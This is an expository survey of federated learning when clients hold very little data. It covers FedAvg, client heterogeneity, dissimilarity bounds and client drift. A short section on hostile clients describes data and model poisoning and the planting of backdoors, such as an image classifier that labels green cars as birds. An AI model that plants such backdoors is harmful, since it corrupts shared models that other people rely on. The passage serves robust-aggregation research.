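# Federated learning when each client has very little data: client differences, poisoning and robust aggregation

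## How federated training works and how little data a client may hold

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. In ordinary training, engineers gather all the examples (photos, sentences, scans) in one place, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on those examples are small. In federated learning, the examples stay on the phone or in the hospital where they were produced. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the parameters to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones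 in mind, since what people type and photograph is good training data and much of it is private. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and training that reaches millions of devices.

A client may hold anywhere from one example to a few dozen, while the model has thousands or millions of parameters. So few examples are a poor sample, so honest clients send conflicting updates. This makes it hard for the server to tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data.

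*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the problem with a phone keyboard. The keyboard's maker wants to learn which words people mean when they make a given typo, and how often they mean each one. One person makes that typo a few times at most, so the maker has to combine data from many people. But people differ, for example in the width of their fingers, and a few may be hostile. Qiao and Valiant recall the "Google bombing" of 2006, which made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure", and they expect groups to try to manipulate autocorrect in the same way.

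*Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes how Google used federated learning to teach a model newly typed words from users of Gboard, its phone keyboard, which had over a billion installs by 2018. The model was trained on the phones themselves, and its top three guesses included the correct next character 55.8% of the time.

### One round of federated averaging

Let there be m clients, and let client i hold n_i examples. The average number of examples per client is n, so all clients together hold mn. The model is a list w of d parameters. Write F_i(w) for the average loss, a measure of error, of model w on client i's examples. Training looks for the w that minimises

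$$f(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_i}{mn}\,F_i(w),$$

which is the average loss over all mn examples, exactly as if someone had pooled them. (McMahan and colleagues write K for the number of clients and n for the total number of examples.) Their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, repeats the following round:

1. The server picks a cohort, a random subset of the clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
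2. The server sends the current model w_t to every client in the cohort.
3. Each client splits its examples into small batches of size B and goes through all of them E times. After each batch it moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. This makes about E·n_i/B local steps.
4. Each client sends back its new model, or equivalently the difference from w_t. That difference is the client update.
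5. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its client's share of the cohort's examples, and the average becomes w_{t+1}.

Many systems add secure aggregation to the last step, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the client updates.

Clients take several local steps per round to reduce communication, which on phones is a much greater constraint than computation. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict the next word in 10 million social network posts, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients, with 200 clients per round. The model needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy when each client computed a single gradient (the direction of steepest increase in its loss) per round, but only 35 rounds with FedAvg's several local steps.

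If a client's whole dataset fits into one batch and the client goes through it once, it takes one step, and its update is the gradient on its own examples times the step size. The weighted average of these updates is the gradient on the cohort's pooled examples times the same step size. FedAvg is then equivalent to ordinary training on a batch spread over many phones, and it makes no difference how few examples each phone contributed. Extra passes can cause problems, however, because a client with one example can only take further steps on that same example. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports this limit in simulations at Apple of a model that chooses which app should answer a spoken request. With one data point per simulated user, up to three local passes worked well, but more than three made training diverge, even with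 small local steps.

### Millions of phones or two hospitals

Federated training is called cross-device when it runs on phones, watches and similar devices, and cross-silo when it runs among organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical orders of magnitude for phones: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round usually drop out before it ends. Each phone will probably take part at most once, and the server cannot identify individual phones, so it cannot build a record of which ones behave well.

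In federated training between organisations, Avent and colleagues put the number of clients at two to a hundred, with each client almost always reachable and taking part in most rounds. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) reports a deployment for children's radiotherapy with two clients, one in the network of the German Cancer Research Center and one at the University Medical Center in Utrecht. Firewalls kept the two from connecting directly, so the German client's model weights passed through a cloud storage folder.

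Organisations are not always short of data. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), for example, covers the training of a large language model across three US nuclear security laboratories. Organisations that do hold little data are worse off than phones in one respect. A phone system can make up for having very little data per client (n) by having a very large number of clients (m), whereas two hospitals with few scans each also have little data in total.

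### How many examples real clients hold

Much federated learning research simulates clients by splitting a standard dataset, so the researcher decides how much data each client gets. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) instead built a benchmark from data linked to real users or authors, and it remains a convenient source of figures on how much data each client holds.

| Dataset in LEAF | One client is | Clients | Mean examples per client | Standard deviation |
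|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent140 (tweets) | a Twitter user | 660,120 | 2.42 | 4.71 |
| CelebA (face photos) | a celebrity | 9,343 | 21.44 | 7.63 |
| Reddit (comments, December 2017) | a Reddit user | 1,660,820 | 34.07 | 62.95 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | a writer | 3,550 | 226.83 | 88.94 |
| Shakespeare (lines of plays) | a speaking role | 1,129 | 3,743.28 | 6,212.26 |

The means span three orders of magnitude, so "small clients" can describe those in Sent140 but hardly those in Shakespeare. *A Privacy Preserving System for Movie Recommendations Using Federated Learning* (2023) counts only 8 Shakespeare roles with fewer than 10 examples and 114 with fewer than 100. In three of the five datasets, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, which suggests that many clients have very little data and a few have a great deal. FedAvg's weights then give those few clients most of the influence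 over the global model.

The clients with the least data also fare worst. When Caldas and colleagues included Twitter users with as few as three tweets, the median accuracy per client fell only slightly, but the 25th percentile fell sharply. Some of that drop may come from how accuracy is measured, since a client with a single test tweet can only score 0% or 100%.

In more recent work, Ji and colleagues set the mean at one data point per user. Vepakomma, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample*, study clients with exactly one, and give fitness trackers, body-worn sensors and daily event monitors as examples. In medicine, Kamp, Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Federated Learning from Small Datasets*, note that a site often has only a few dozen samples. They test on brain scans and chest X-rays with 8 images per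 client, but the images come from public datasets that they divided among simulated clients.

### What "too little data" can mean

People who say that a client has too little data may mean that n is below d, that the total mn is below d, or that n is too small for the client to learn anything useful alone. These conditions are easy to confuse but have different consequences.

When a client has fewer examples than the model has parameters (n < d), its data usually cannot determine the parameters. This is normal for neural networks on phones. In the social network experiment, clients had fewer than 20 posts each on average, while the model had 4,950,544 parameters. The total across all clients, 10 million posts, was still above d.

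When mn is below d, even pooling all the clients' data would not determine the parameters. In McMahan and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 100 clients held 600 images each, 60,000 in all, and the larger of the two networks had 1,663,370 parameters. FedAvg still reached 99.44% accuracy on test images. A model can therefore perform well in practice when mn is below d, but statistical guarantees that assume more examples than parameters do not apply.

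Whether a client could learn alone depends on the task as well as on n. For the typing example the answer has a formula. Let d be the number of words people might have meant. (Qiao and Valiant write n for this number, k for the examples per person and ε for the hostile fraction.) A person who estimates the d frequencies from n typos of their own makes an expected error, in the worst case, of order

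$$\sqrt{d/n},$$

where the error adds up the absolute mistakes over all d words and can never exceed 2. Suppose d is 100 and each person has made the typo 4 times. The formula gives 5, which is to say nothing learned. A million such people together hold 4 million examples, and if they are all alike and all honest, their pooled error is of order 0.005. Most of the trouble in small-client federated learning comes from that "if".

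In this simple problem, n below d and being unable to learn alone amount to nearly the same thing. With other models they come apart. On CelebA, with about 21 photos per client, Caldas and colleagues found that models trained by each client alone averaged 65.29% accuracy against 89.46% for FedAvg. On a synthetic dataset they found the reverse, 87.34% for local models and 71.89% for FedAvg. By construction about half of the synthetic clients have 25 examples or fewer, so they are not much richer than the celebrities. But each has its own true model, and a single shared one fits them badly. (The score counts every example equally, so the larger clients, with up to 1,000 examples, carry most of it.)

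Does a client need to be able to learn alone before averaging can help? Kamp and colleagues argue that it does, up to a point. They analyse a server that replaces the average with a Radon point, a kind of central point among the clients' models. Let p be the probability that a client's own model misses a target accuracy. For convex problems, h levels of this aggregation bring the probability of a miss down to at most

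$$\big((d+2)\,p\big)^{2^h}.$$

The bound shrinks very fast if p is below 1/(d+2) and is worthless if p is above it. A worthless bound does not prove that aggregation fails, but their experiment suggests that it can. They gave 441 clients two examples each from a particle physics dataset and trained a linear model on 18 features, so 19 parameters with an intercept. Federated training with the Radon point reached 65% test accuracy. Training on the 882 pooled examples reached 77%, and so did a variant of the federated method in which the server passes each model from client to client between aggregations, so that every model is trained on more data. The total amount of data was therefore sufficient, and accuracy was lower with the Radon point alone because n, the number of examples per client, was too small.

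The requirement that a client be able to learn alone seems to matter when clients train for long between averages, but it apparently did not hold in the Apple simulations. With one data point per user, Ji and colleagues got 85.2% accuracy with 10,000 users per round and 83% with 1,000, against 85.6% for the same network trained centrally. Their clients probably didn't need to learn alone because each took at most three steps from a shared starting point before the server averaged thousands of results, which is close to ordinary batch training.

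Vepakomma and colleagues are more pessimistic about clients with a single example. They argue that the standard method fails in this case because an update from one example is of little use, particularly early in training, and privacy noise makes it even less useful. They probably disagree with Ji and colleagues partly because the two groups add noise at different points. Vepakomma and colleagues want each client's message to be private on its own, so every client adds noise. Ji and colleagues used a central mechanism, which needs only enough noise to hide one user in the combined update of thousands.

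### Hostile clients

The last quantity, α, is the fraction of malicious clients, and its meaning depends heavily on m. An attacker who owns one phone among a hundred million will probably never enter a cohort twice, but if one of two hospitals is compromised, α is one half in every round.

An attacker can tamper with a client's training data or with the update it sends. In data poisoning, someone alters the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then follows the protocol correctly. In model poisoning, a malicious client sends an update it has made up, which need not correspond to any dataset. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still uses this division. Every poisoned dataset leads to some update, so model poisoning can do whatever data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger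 but knew of no formal statement of this. However, data poisoning may be open to far more people, since entering bad data on a phone takes less skill than rewriting its software.

An attacker can use either route to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on a few chosen inputs and work normally on everything else. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the people running the training may not notice the attack.

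The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes a client that may send anything, including an update tailored to what the honest clients are sending. Theorists assume this worst case because a defence that works against it also works against data poisoning. The assumption may be too pessimistic for a client that can only tamper with its own few examples, and Avent and colleagues suggest that a defence built for data poisoning alone could do better.

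## Real differences between clients and differences caused by small samples

An honest client may send an unusual update because its data really differs from everyone else's, or because it holds too few examples to represent quite ordinary data. Small samples have this effect even when all clients draw from the same source. Suppose the source is a photo collection in which ten kinds of animal are equally common. A client with five photos misses any given kind with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so on average it sees

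$$10\,(1-0.9^5)\approx 4.1$$

kinds. Two such clients have fewer than two kinds in common on average. With 50 photos each, both would see nearly all ten.

Researchers often create dissimilar clients on purpose by sorting a dataset by class and dividing the pieces among clients. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* that the extreme version, with one class per client, is called a "pathological partition". A client with one example always has only one class, even if the data was divided at random.

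### Two parts of the spread

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, model federated data as the result of two draws: first a client, then examples from that client's own distribution. Both draws contribute to the spread of the client gradients. For a given model w, let g_i be the gradient that client i would compute with unlimited data, g the average of the g_i over all clients, and ĝ_i the gradient that client i computes from its n examples. Then

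$$\hat g_i-g=(g_i-g)+(\hat g_i-g_i),$$

which is the client's real difference plus its sampling error. Over the possible draws of a client's examples, the sampling error averages to zero. The cross term therefore vanishes when one squares both sides and takes the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_i-g\|^2=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here τ² is the between-client difference, the average of ‖g_i − g‖², and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient around its own client's g_i.

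With τ² = 1 and σ² = 100, the spread is 101 at n = 1, 11 at n = 10 and 1.1 at n = 1,000, although the real differences between clients are the same in all three cases. Sampling noise makes up 99% of the spread at n = 1 and about 9% at n = 1,000. Sampling noise and real differences contribute equally at n = 100.

When clients hold different amounts of data, the average of 1/n_i replaces 1/n in the formula, and the smallest clients dominate that average. If half the clients have 1 example and half have 99, the mean is 50, but the noise is about 25 times what it would be if every client had 50. The formula also assumes that a client's examples are independent. Consecutive video frames, an example Kairouz and colleagues mention, are highly correlated, so a hundred of them reduce the noise by much less than a factor of a hundred.

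*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) contains a bound of the same kind that holds, with high probability, for every client and every model w at once. Up to a constant factor in the last term, no client's gradient is further from the average than

$$\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{d\log(nd)}{n}},$$

where κ is the largest real difference between a client and the average. According to this bound, sampling noise is sure to be small only once n is well above d. In McMahan and colleagues' next-word experiment, with almost 5 million parameters and fewer than 20 posts per client, d/n alone is about 250,000. This is a worst case, because the proof allows for noise in all d directions and real gradients may vary in far fewer.

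### Kinds of between-client difference

Kairouz and colleagues sort the differences by what varies from client to client:

- Labels. Some classes are more common for some clients. Kangaroos appear in photos from Australia and from zoos, and hardly anywhere else.
- Inputs. People who write the same words use different stroke widths and slants. The inputs that go with one label can also vary: parked cars are covered in snow in some parts of the United States and not in others.
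- The labelling rule. Two people may attach different labels to the same input, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence or choose the next word.
- Dataset size. One client may hold two tweets and another several hundred.

Dataset size affects only the noise, not τ². Jimenez and colleagues point out that dataset size can be counted directly, whereas the other differences between clients belong to the process that generates the data, and no finite dataset reveals them with certainty. Most experiments simulate differences in labels. Of the 235 papers in their survey, 27% drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions and lets the experimenter adjust how uneven they are, and 20% sorted the data by class and divided the pieces among clients.

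Clients with very different inputs can still have the same expected gradient. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) consider such clients when their labels all follow one linear rule with some random error, y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + ε. With unlimited data, every client's gradient would be zero at w = w\*, so τ² is zero there. Any spread that remains at w\* comes from ε and the small samples, and it can be arbitrarily large if ε varies enough. Away from w\*, the clients' expected gradients differ, so τ² depends on the model at which one measures it as well as on the clients.

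Differences in the labelling rule are more serious. If clients have different best models, their gradients disagree even at the best shared model, and more data does not remove the disagreement. Kairouz and colleagues conclude that one shared model may be appropriate when only the inputs differ, but that clients with different labelling rules may need their own models.

### What one example per client can reveal

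At n = 1, the spread of client gradients is τ² + σ², where τ² comes from real differences between clients and σ² from sampling. The server cannot separate the two from a single round with one gradient per client. Between-client difference is still meaningful, because it refers to the gradients clients would have with unlimited data.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies large populations with few observations of each member, such as a million people with five years of flu records. Suppose a million coins are flipped once each and half land heads. The results look the same whether all the coins are fair or half always land heads and half always land tails. A second flip of each coin distinguishes these cases, because fair coins give one head and one tail half the time and coins with fixed outcomes never do. Two flips per coin are also enough to measure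 variation between these extremes. If half of all flips are heads and 30% of the coins land heads twice, the variance of the coins' probabilities of heads is 0.30 − 0.5² = 0.05.

Two flips per coin are enough to estimate the variance of the coins' biases (their probabilities of heads), but not the full distribution. With t flips per coin, the results depend only on the first t moments of that distribution, which are the averages of p, p², …, pᵗ, where p is a coin's bias. Tian and colleagues proved that any method has an expected error above 1/(4t) on some populations, however many coins there are. They measured error as the average distance between the true and estimated biases once both are sorted.

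Two examples per client are enough to separate real differences between clients from sampling noise, just as two flips per coin are enough to separate differences in bias from chance. Let a and b be a client's gradients on two examples at the same w, and let g be the average gradient over all clients. Averaged over clients, half of ‖a − b‖² estimates σ², the variance within a client, and the inner product of a − g and b − g estimates τ², the variance between clients. A client could compute ‖a − b‖² itself and report only that number, though a malicious client could report a false one.

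If a client returns in a later round with the same example, its sampling error is the same, so the extra round doesn't help show whether the client really differs from the others. A later round does help if the client has collected a new example and the server can link the two visits, but servers usually can't link visits from phones.

### Bounds on gradient dissimilarity

Proofs about convergence and robustness need some limit on how far the clients' gradients can spread. The simplest is G-gradient dissimilarity, which requires a number G such that, for every model w,

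$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla f(w)\|^2\le G^2.$$

f is the plain average of the clients' losses. If some clients are malicious, both averages include only the honest ones. F_i is the loss on the examples client i holds, so the left-hand side includes sampling noise.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that there may be no such G, even for two honest clients with one example each. The clients fit the line y = wx by least squares, with loss ½(wx − y)². One client holds the point x = 1, y = 0, so its loss is w²/2 and its gradient is w. The other holds x = 0, y = 1, so its loss is ½ whatever w is, and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is w/2, and each client's gradient is w/2 away from it. The spread is therefore w²/4, which is 25 at w = 10 and 250,000 at w = 1,000.

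They therefore work with (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the spread increase with the average gradient:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla f(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla f(w)\|^2.$$

This B is unrelated to the batch size in FedAvg. In the example, ‖∇f(w)‖² is also w²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough. Allouah and colleagues proved that suitable values of G and B exist for a large class of problems with convex client losses, including least squares.

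The two clients may not really differ, because both points could come from one distribution that produces each half the time. Then τ² would be zero, and many clients with n examples each would have a spread of about w²/(4n), which makes B² about 1/n.

With more parameters, sampling alone can make B much larger. Take the linear rule of Wang and colleagues and give every client the same input distribution, d independent standard normal features, so that τ² is zero at every w. Let s² be the variance of the label error ε. With very many clients, the spread works out as

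$$\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|\nabla f(w)\|^2+\frac{d\,s^2}{n}.$$

So B² is (d + 1)/n and G² is ds²/n. With 99 features, B² is 100 at n = 1 and 0.1 at n = 1,000. A large B matters for security because it lowers the breakdown point, the fraction of malicious clients at which guarantees on the error become impossible.

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) had already noted in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* that sampling affects a closely related measure of dissimilarity. (Their B² is 1 + B² in the notation used here, with G = 0.) Their measure exceeds 1 even when all clients draw from the same distribution, and approaches 1 as the smallest client's dataset grows. They also found that training converged better where the measured dissimilarity was lower. But the Twitter accounts in their experiments averaged 53 tweets, compared with 2.42 for all accounts in Sent140, so they probably had far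 less sampling noise than the full dataset would.

### When pooling beats training alone

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) contrasts two imaginary cases. Clients that all held exactly the same examples would gain nothing from training together, whereas clients with different examples from the same distribution would all gain, because together they have a larger sample. Real clients' distributions also differ, so a shared model suits none of them exactly, and training together helps only if the benefit of the larger sample outweighs the harm from this mismatch.

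In the simplest task, each client wants to know the mean of its own distribution. (With loss ½‖w − x‖² the gradient is w − x, so τ² and σ² keep their meaning.) A client that uses only its own n examples has an expected squared error of σ²/n. If all m clients use the overall average instead, the noise falls to σ²/(mn), but the average client's mean differs from the overall one, which adds τ²(1 − 1/m). Pooling gives the lower error exactly when

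$$\tau^2<\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The number of clients cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether pooling is better. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 100, pooling is better for clients with fewer than 100 examples. These clients' gradients differ mostly because of sampling noise.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved a similar result for smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Let R² be the average squared distance of the clients' own best models from the mean of those models. Ignoring constants, and for clients of similar size, the guarantees on the error are

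$$\text{FedAvg: }\ \frac{1}{mn}+R^2,\qquad\qquad \text{training alone: }\ \frac1n.$$

(Chen and colleagues write N for the total mn.) Training alone becomes better than FedAvg once R² exceeds about 1/n. With 1,000 clients, R² = 0.01 and 10 examples per client, FedAvg's figure is 0.0101, against 0.1 for training alone. With 1,000 examples per client, FedAvg's figure is still about 0.01, while the figure for training alone falls to 0.001. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the better of the two by more than a constant factor.

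The theorem does not strictly cover the smallest clients. It requires each client's own loss to be strongly convex, and in the logistic regression problem that Chen and colleagues use to prove the limit, this takes more examples per client than there are parameters. When a client has fewer examples than parameters, many models usually fit its data equally well, and the guarantee for training alone no longer holds. The advice to pool probably still applies, because training alone is then less attractive, but this is an extrapolation from the theorem.

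A client can also mix its own model with the shared one. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves that, when estimating a single number, some amount of mixing always beats the local model alone if the local model has nonzero variance. In the mean-estimation task with very many clients, the best weight on a client's own average is τ²/(τ² + σ²/n). At n = 100 in the running example, this weight is one half and the error is 0.5, while pooling and training alone each give an error of 1. In this task, mixing at most halves the error of the better of those two, so the gain doesn't show up in an analysis that ignores constant factors.

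Choosing well requires a rough estimate of τ². Chen and colleagues suggest training both ways and comparing the test errors, but a client with a single example has nothing left to test on once it has trained.

Whether federated training is better than training alone can also differ between clients in one system. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) compares the guarantees of the two approaches for each client, for models whose predictions feed into decisions. Federated training has the better guarantee when the benefit of the larger sample exceeds a penalty for the mismatch between the client's objective and the average one. A client with a lot of data and an unusual objective may therefore do better alone, while clients with little data in the same system gain from pooling.

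*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) shows, for mean estimation, that malicious clients add an error term when clients pool their information. This term equals the heterogeneity among honest clients times a factor that is at best of order α, the fraction of clients that are malicious. Close collaboration can still help when α is small and the honest clients are similar.

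## What local training steps do to convergence

When clients' losses differ, FedAvg's local steps move each client's model towards that client's own optimum, which is called client drift. These drifts do not always cancel when the models are averaged, so training can converge to a model that is not the best one for the clients as a group.

### Two clients that settle in the wrong place

Take a model with one parameter w and two clients whose losses have the form ½a(w − c)². Here c is the client's own optimum and a is the curvature, which determines how steeply the loss rises away from c. One client has a = 1 and c = 0, and the other has a = 0.1 and c = 1. The average loss is lowest where the two gradients a(w − c) add up to zero:

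$$w^*=\frac{\sum_i a_ic_i}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{0.1}{1.1}\approx 0.091.$$

Each local step with step size η multiplies a client's distance from its own optimum by 1 − ηa. After K steps the client has therefore moved by (1 − (1 − ηa)^K)(c − w). The server's average stops changing when the two clients' moves cancel, which happens at

$$w_\infty=\frac{\sum_i p_i c_i}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad p_i=1-(1-\eta a_i)^K.$$

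The weight p_i is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that client i covers in one round. With η = 0.1 and K = 50, the weights are 0.995 and 0.395, and FedAvg settles at 0.284, where the average loss is 45% above its minimum. With unlimited local steps, both clients reach their own optima, so both weights are 1 and the model settles at 0.5, where the average loss is three times its minimum. With a single step, the weights are ηa_i and the model settles at the true optimum. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for any number of clients and parameters, with matrices in place of the a_i, in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*.

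The error occurs only when the two clients differ in both curvature and optimum. If their curvatures were the same, their weights would be equal and FedAvg would settle at w\*, and if they shared an optimum, the weights would not matter.

Smaller steps reduce the error but slow training. With η = 0.01 and 50 local steps, the model settles at 0.110, but each round covers 22% of the remaining distance to that point, compared with 69% at η = 0.1.

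### Drift among clients drawn from one distribution

Clients with one example each differ in curvature even when they all draw from the same distribution. In least squares, a client that holds the example (x, y) has the loss

$$\tfrac12(wx-y)^2=\tfrac12x^2\Big(w-\frac yx\Big)^2,$$

so its curvature is x² and its optimum is y/x. If x is standard normal, the curvature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. For a client with n examples the standard deviation is √(2/n), which is only 0.045 at n = 1,000.

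Small n can therefore cause drift even when all clients draw from the same distribution. Suppose that distribution produces x = 1, y = 0 half the time and x = y = 0.316 the other half. These two examples give the same losses as the two clients above, so a large population of one-example clients settles at 0.284, again with 50 local steps of size 0.1. The population settles at 0.173 with 2 examples per client, at 0.103 with 10, and at the true optimum of 0.091 with very many.

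In some problems this kind of drift cancels out. When all clients' labels follow one linear rule plus independent random error, the error moves each client's optimum up or down regardless of the client's curvature, so the drifts of many clients average to zero. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, FedAvg then converges to the true model as the number of clients grows, even if each client has very few examples and takes many local steps. The two-example distribution does not meet their condition because no single line through the origin fits both examples, so the error that remains at w\* depends on x. Small samples seem to cause lasting drift mainly when the model cannot express the true relation between inputs and labels.

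Even when drift cancels, extra local steps may help little. Suppose the linear rule holds, the d features are independent and standard normal, and each client has n examples, with n below d. Unlimited local steps fit those examples exactly, but they change the model in only n of its d directions. Averaged over very many clients, the distance to the true model shrinks by a factor of 1 − n/d per round, which is 1% per round for d = 100 and n = 1. If each client took one step of size 1, the average would reach the true model in one round, because the average loss has curvature 1 in every direction. FedAvg can match this if the server multiplies the average update by d/n.

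### What the convergence bounds establish

The bounds below leave out constant factors and use these symbols:

- K is the number of local steps per round, and R is the number of rounds.
- L is the largest curvature of any client's loss.
- D is the distance from the starting model to the best shared model w\*.
- ν² is the variance of the gradients a client computes on random batches, measured around the gradient on all its own examples.
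- G\*² is the average over clients of ‖∇F_i(w\*)‖², the squared gradient at the best shared model.

A client with one example has ν = 0, because every batch contains only that example. Its sampling noise is all included in G\*². With very many clients, G\*² equals τ² + σ²/n, measured at w\*.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that FedAvg converges for smooth, strongly convex losses even when clients differ. After T = KR local steps, the error is at most of order 1/T. But their bound, as Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) restate it in *A Unified Linear Speedup Analysis of Stochastic FedAvg and Nesterov Accelerated FedAvg*, includes the term

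$$\frac{K^2\Gamma^2}{T}=\frac{K\,\Gamma^2}{R},$$

where Γ² limits the average squared size of the clients' gradients. For a fixed number of rounds, the guarantee therefore gets worse as K grows. Li, Yang and colleagues also showed that the step size has to shrink during training. With a constant η the final model can stay a distance of order η from the optimum, even if clients compute their gradients exactly, as in the two-client example.

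FedAvg has a simple competitor in large-batch training. Each client computes K gradients at the server's model without moving, and the server takes one step along their average. This costs the same computation and communication. Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, compared the two for convex losses with all m clients in every round. The error of large-batch training is at most

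$$\frac{LD^2}{R}+\frac{\nu D}{\sqrt{mKR}},$$

which does not depend on how much the clients differ. The best general bound for FedAvg has the same two terms plus two more, one of which is

$$\frac{(L\,G_*^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}.$$

Woodworth and colleagues proved that this dependence on G\* is largely unavoidable. In the worst case, FedAvg does worse than large-batch training unless G\* is below about LD/√R. After 100 rounds, this limit is a tenth of LD, the largest gradient the average loss could have at the start. Small clients can easily exceed it, since reducing each client's data from 100 examples to 1 multiplies the sampling part of G\*² by 100.

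They also trained 25 simulated clients to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Large-batch training did better than FedAvg unless the clients were very similar and K was large.

Patel, Glasgow and colleagues showed that a shared optimum (G\* = 0) is not enough to ensure that local steps help. Their simplest example has two clients and two parameters, and each client's loss depends on only one parameter, a different one for each client. Even with unlimited local steps, each client sets its own parameter perfectly but leaves the other unchanged, so averaging only halves the error in both each round. Doubling the server's step solves this example, but they constructed others in which no choice of step sizes gives a better guarantee than LD²/R. For this class of problems, the best possible method is large-batch training with a form of momentum, whose corresponding term is LD²/R².

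### Do the bounds overstate the harm?

Wang and colleagues argue that these results are too pessimistic, because FedAvg works well on many real federated datasets. The usual measures add up the sizes of the clients' gradient differences, although differences in opposite directions may cancel when the server averages. They instead propose a measure called average drift at optimum. All clients start from w\*, take their local steps, and the server averages their movements. The measure is the length of that average divided by ηK. In the two-client example it is 0.027 for η = 0.1 and K = 50, while each client's gradient at w\* has size 0.091. They found it close to zero on several realistic training tasks, although bounds based on gradient differences were much larger. They accept that FedAvg slows down on artificially divided datasets.

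Small average drift cannot be the whole explanation, however. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever clients share an optimum, and their worst-case examples are of exactly this kind. They conjectured that local steps help when the clients' losses also have similar curvature. Let δ measure how much the clients' curvatures differ. For strongly convex quadratic losses, they proved that the distance between FedAvg's final model and w\* is at most of order

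$$\frac{r\,\delta}{\mu},$$

where r is the typical distance of the clients' optima from w\* and μ is the smallest curvature of any client's loss. In linear regression, δ reflects differences in the inputs and r differences in the labelling rule, so FedAvg ends near the optimum if either is small. This bound gives no guarantee for clients with fewer examples than parameters, because their losses are flat in some directions and μ is zero.

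Later work has confirmed most of the conjecture. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) contains convergence rates that depend on δ, and simulations that vary curvature and gradient differences separately agree with them. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, then proved the conjecture for convex losses in general. Without batch noise, their bound for FedAvg is

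$$\frac{LD^2}{KR}+\frac{(L\delta^2)^{1/3}D^2}{R^{2/3}}+\frac{(L\,G_*^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}.$$

The first term now shrinks with every local step. For large K, the bound is better than that of large-batch training when δ is below about L/√R and G\* is below about LD/√R. The condition on G\* is the limit Woodworth and colleagues had found. Below that limit, similar curvature across clients makes local steps worthwhile. For some combinations of δ and G\*, the best upper and lower bounds still do not match.

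The new theorem probably isn't much use for clients with one example, because it uses the same smoothness constant L for FedAvg and large-batch training. In linear regression with 100 standard normal features, a one-example client's loss has curvature of about 100 in the direction of that example, while the average loss has curvature 1. With enough clients, large-batch training can take steps about 100 times as long as the comparison assumes, so FedAvg can meet the theorem's conditions and still be slower. The theorem also covers only convex losses, which excludes most neural networks.

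### Correcting drift with FedProx and SCAFFOLD

A simple remedy is to use many local steps early in training, when fast progress matters more than exactly where the model converges, and then switch to large-batch training. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues calculate that this can take far fewer rounds than large-batch training alone if r and δ are small.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues introduced, changes the local loss instead. Each client minimises

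$$F_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2,$$

where w_t is the model it received and λ controls how strongly the penalty holds it there. In the two-client example with unlimited local steps, the weights become a/(a + λ). The model settles at 0.154 for λ = 1 and at 0.098 for λ = 10, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. But a round with λ = 10 covers only 5% of the remaining distance. FedProx limits drift by keeping clients close to the starting point, so it also limits their progress.

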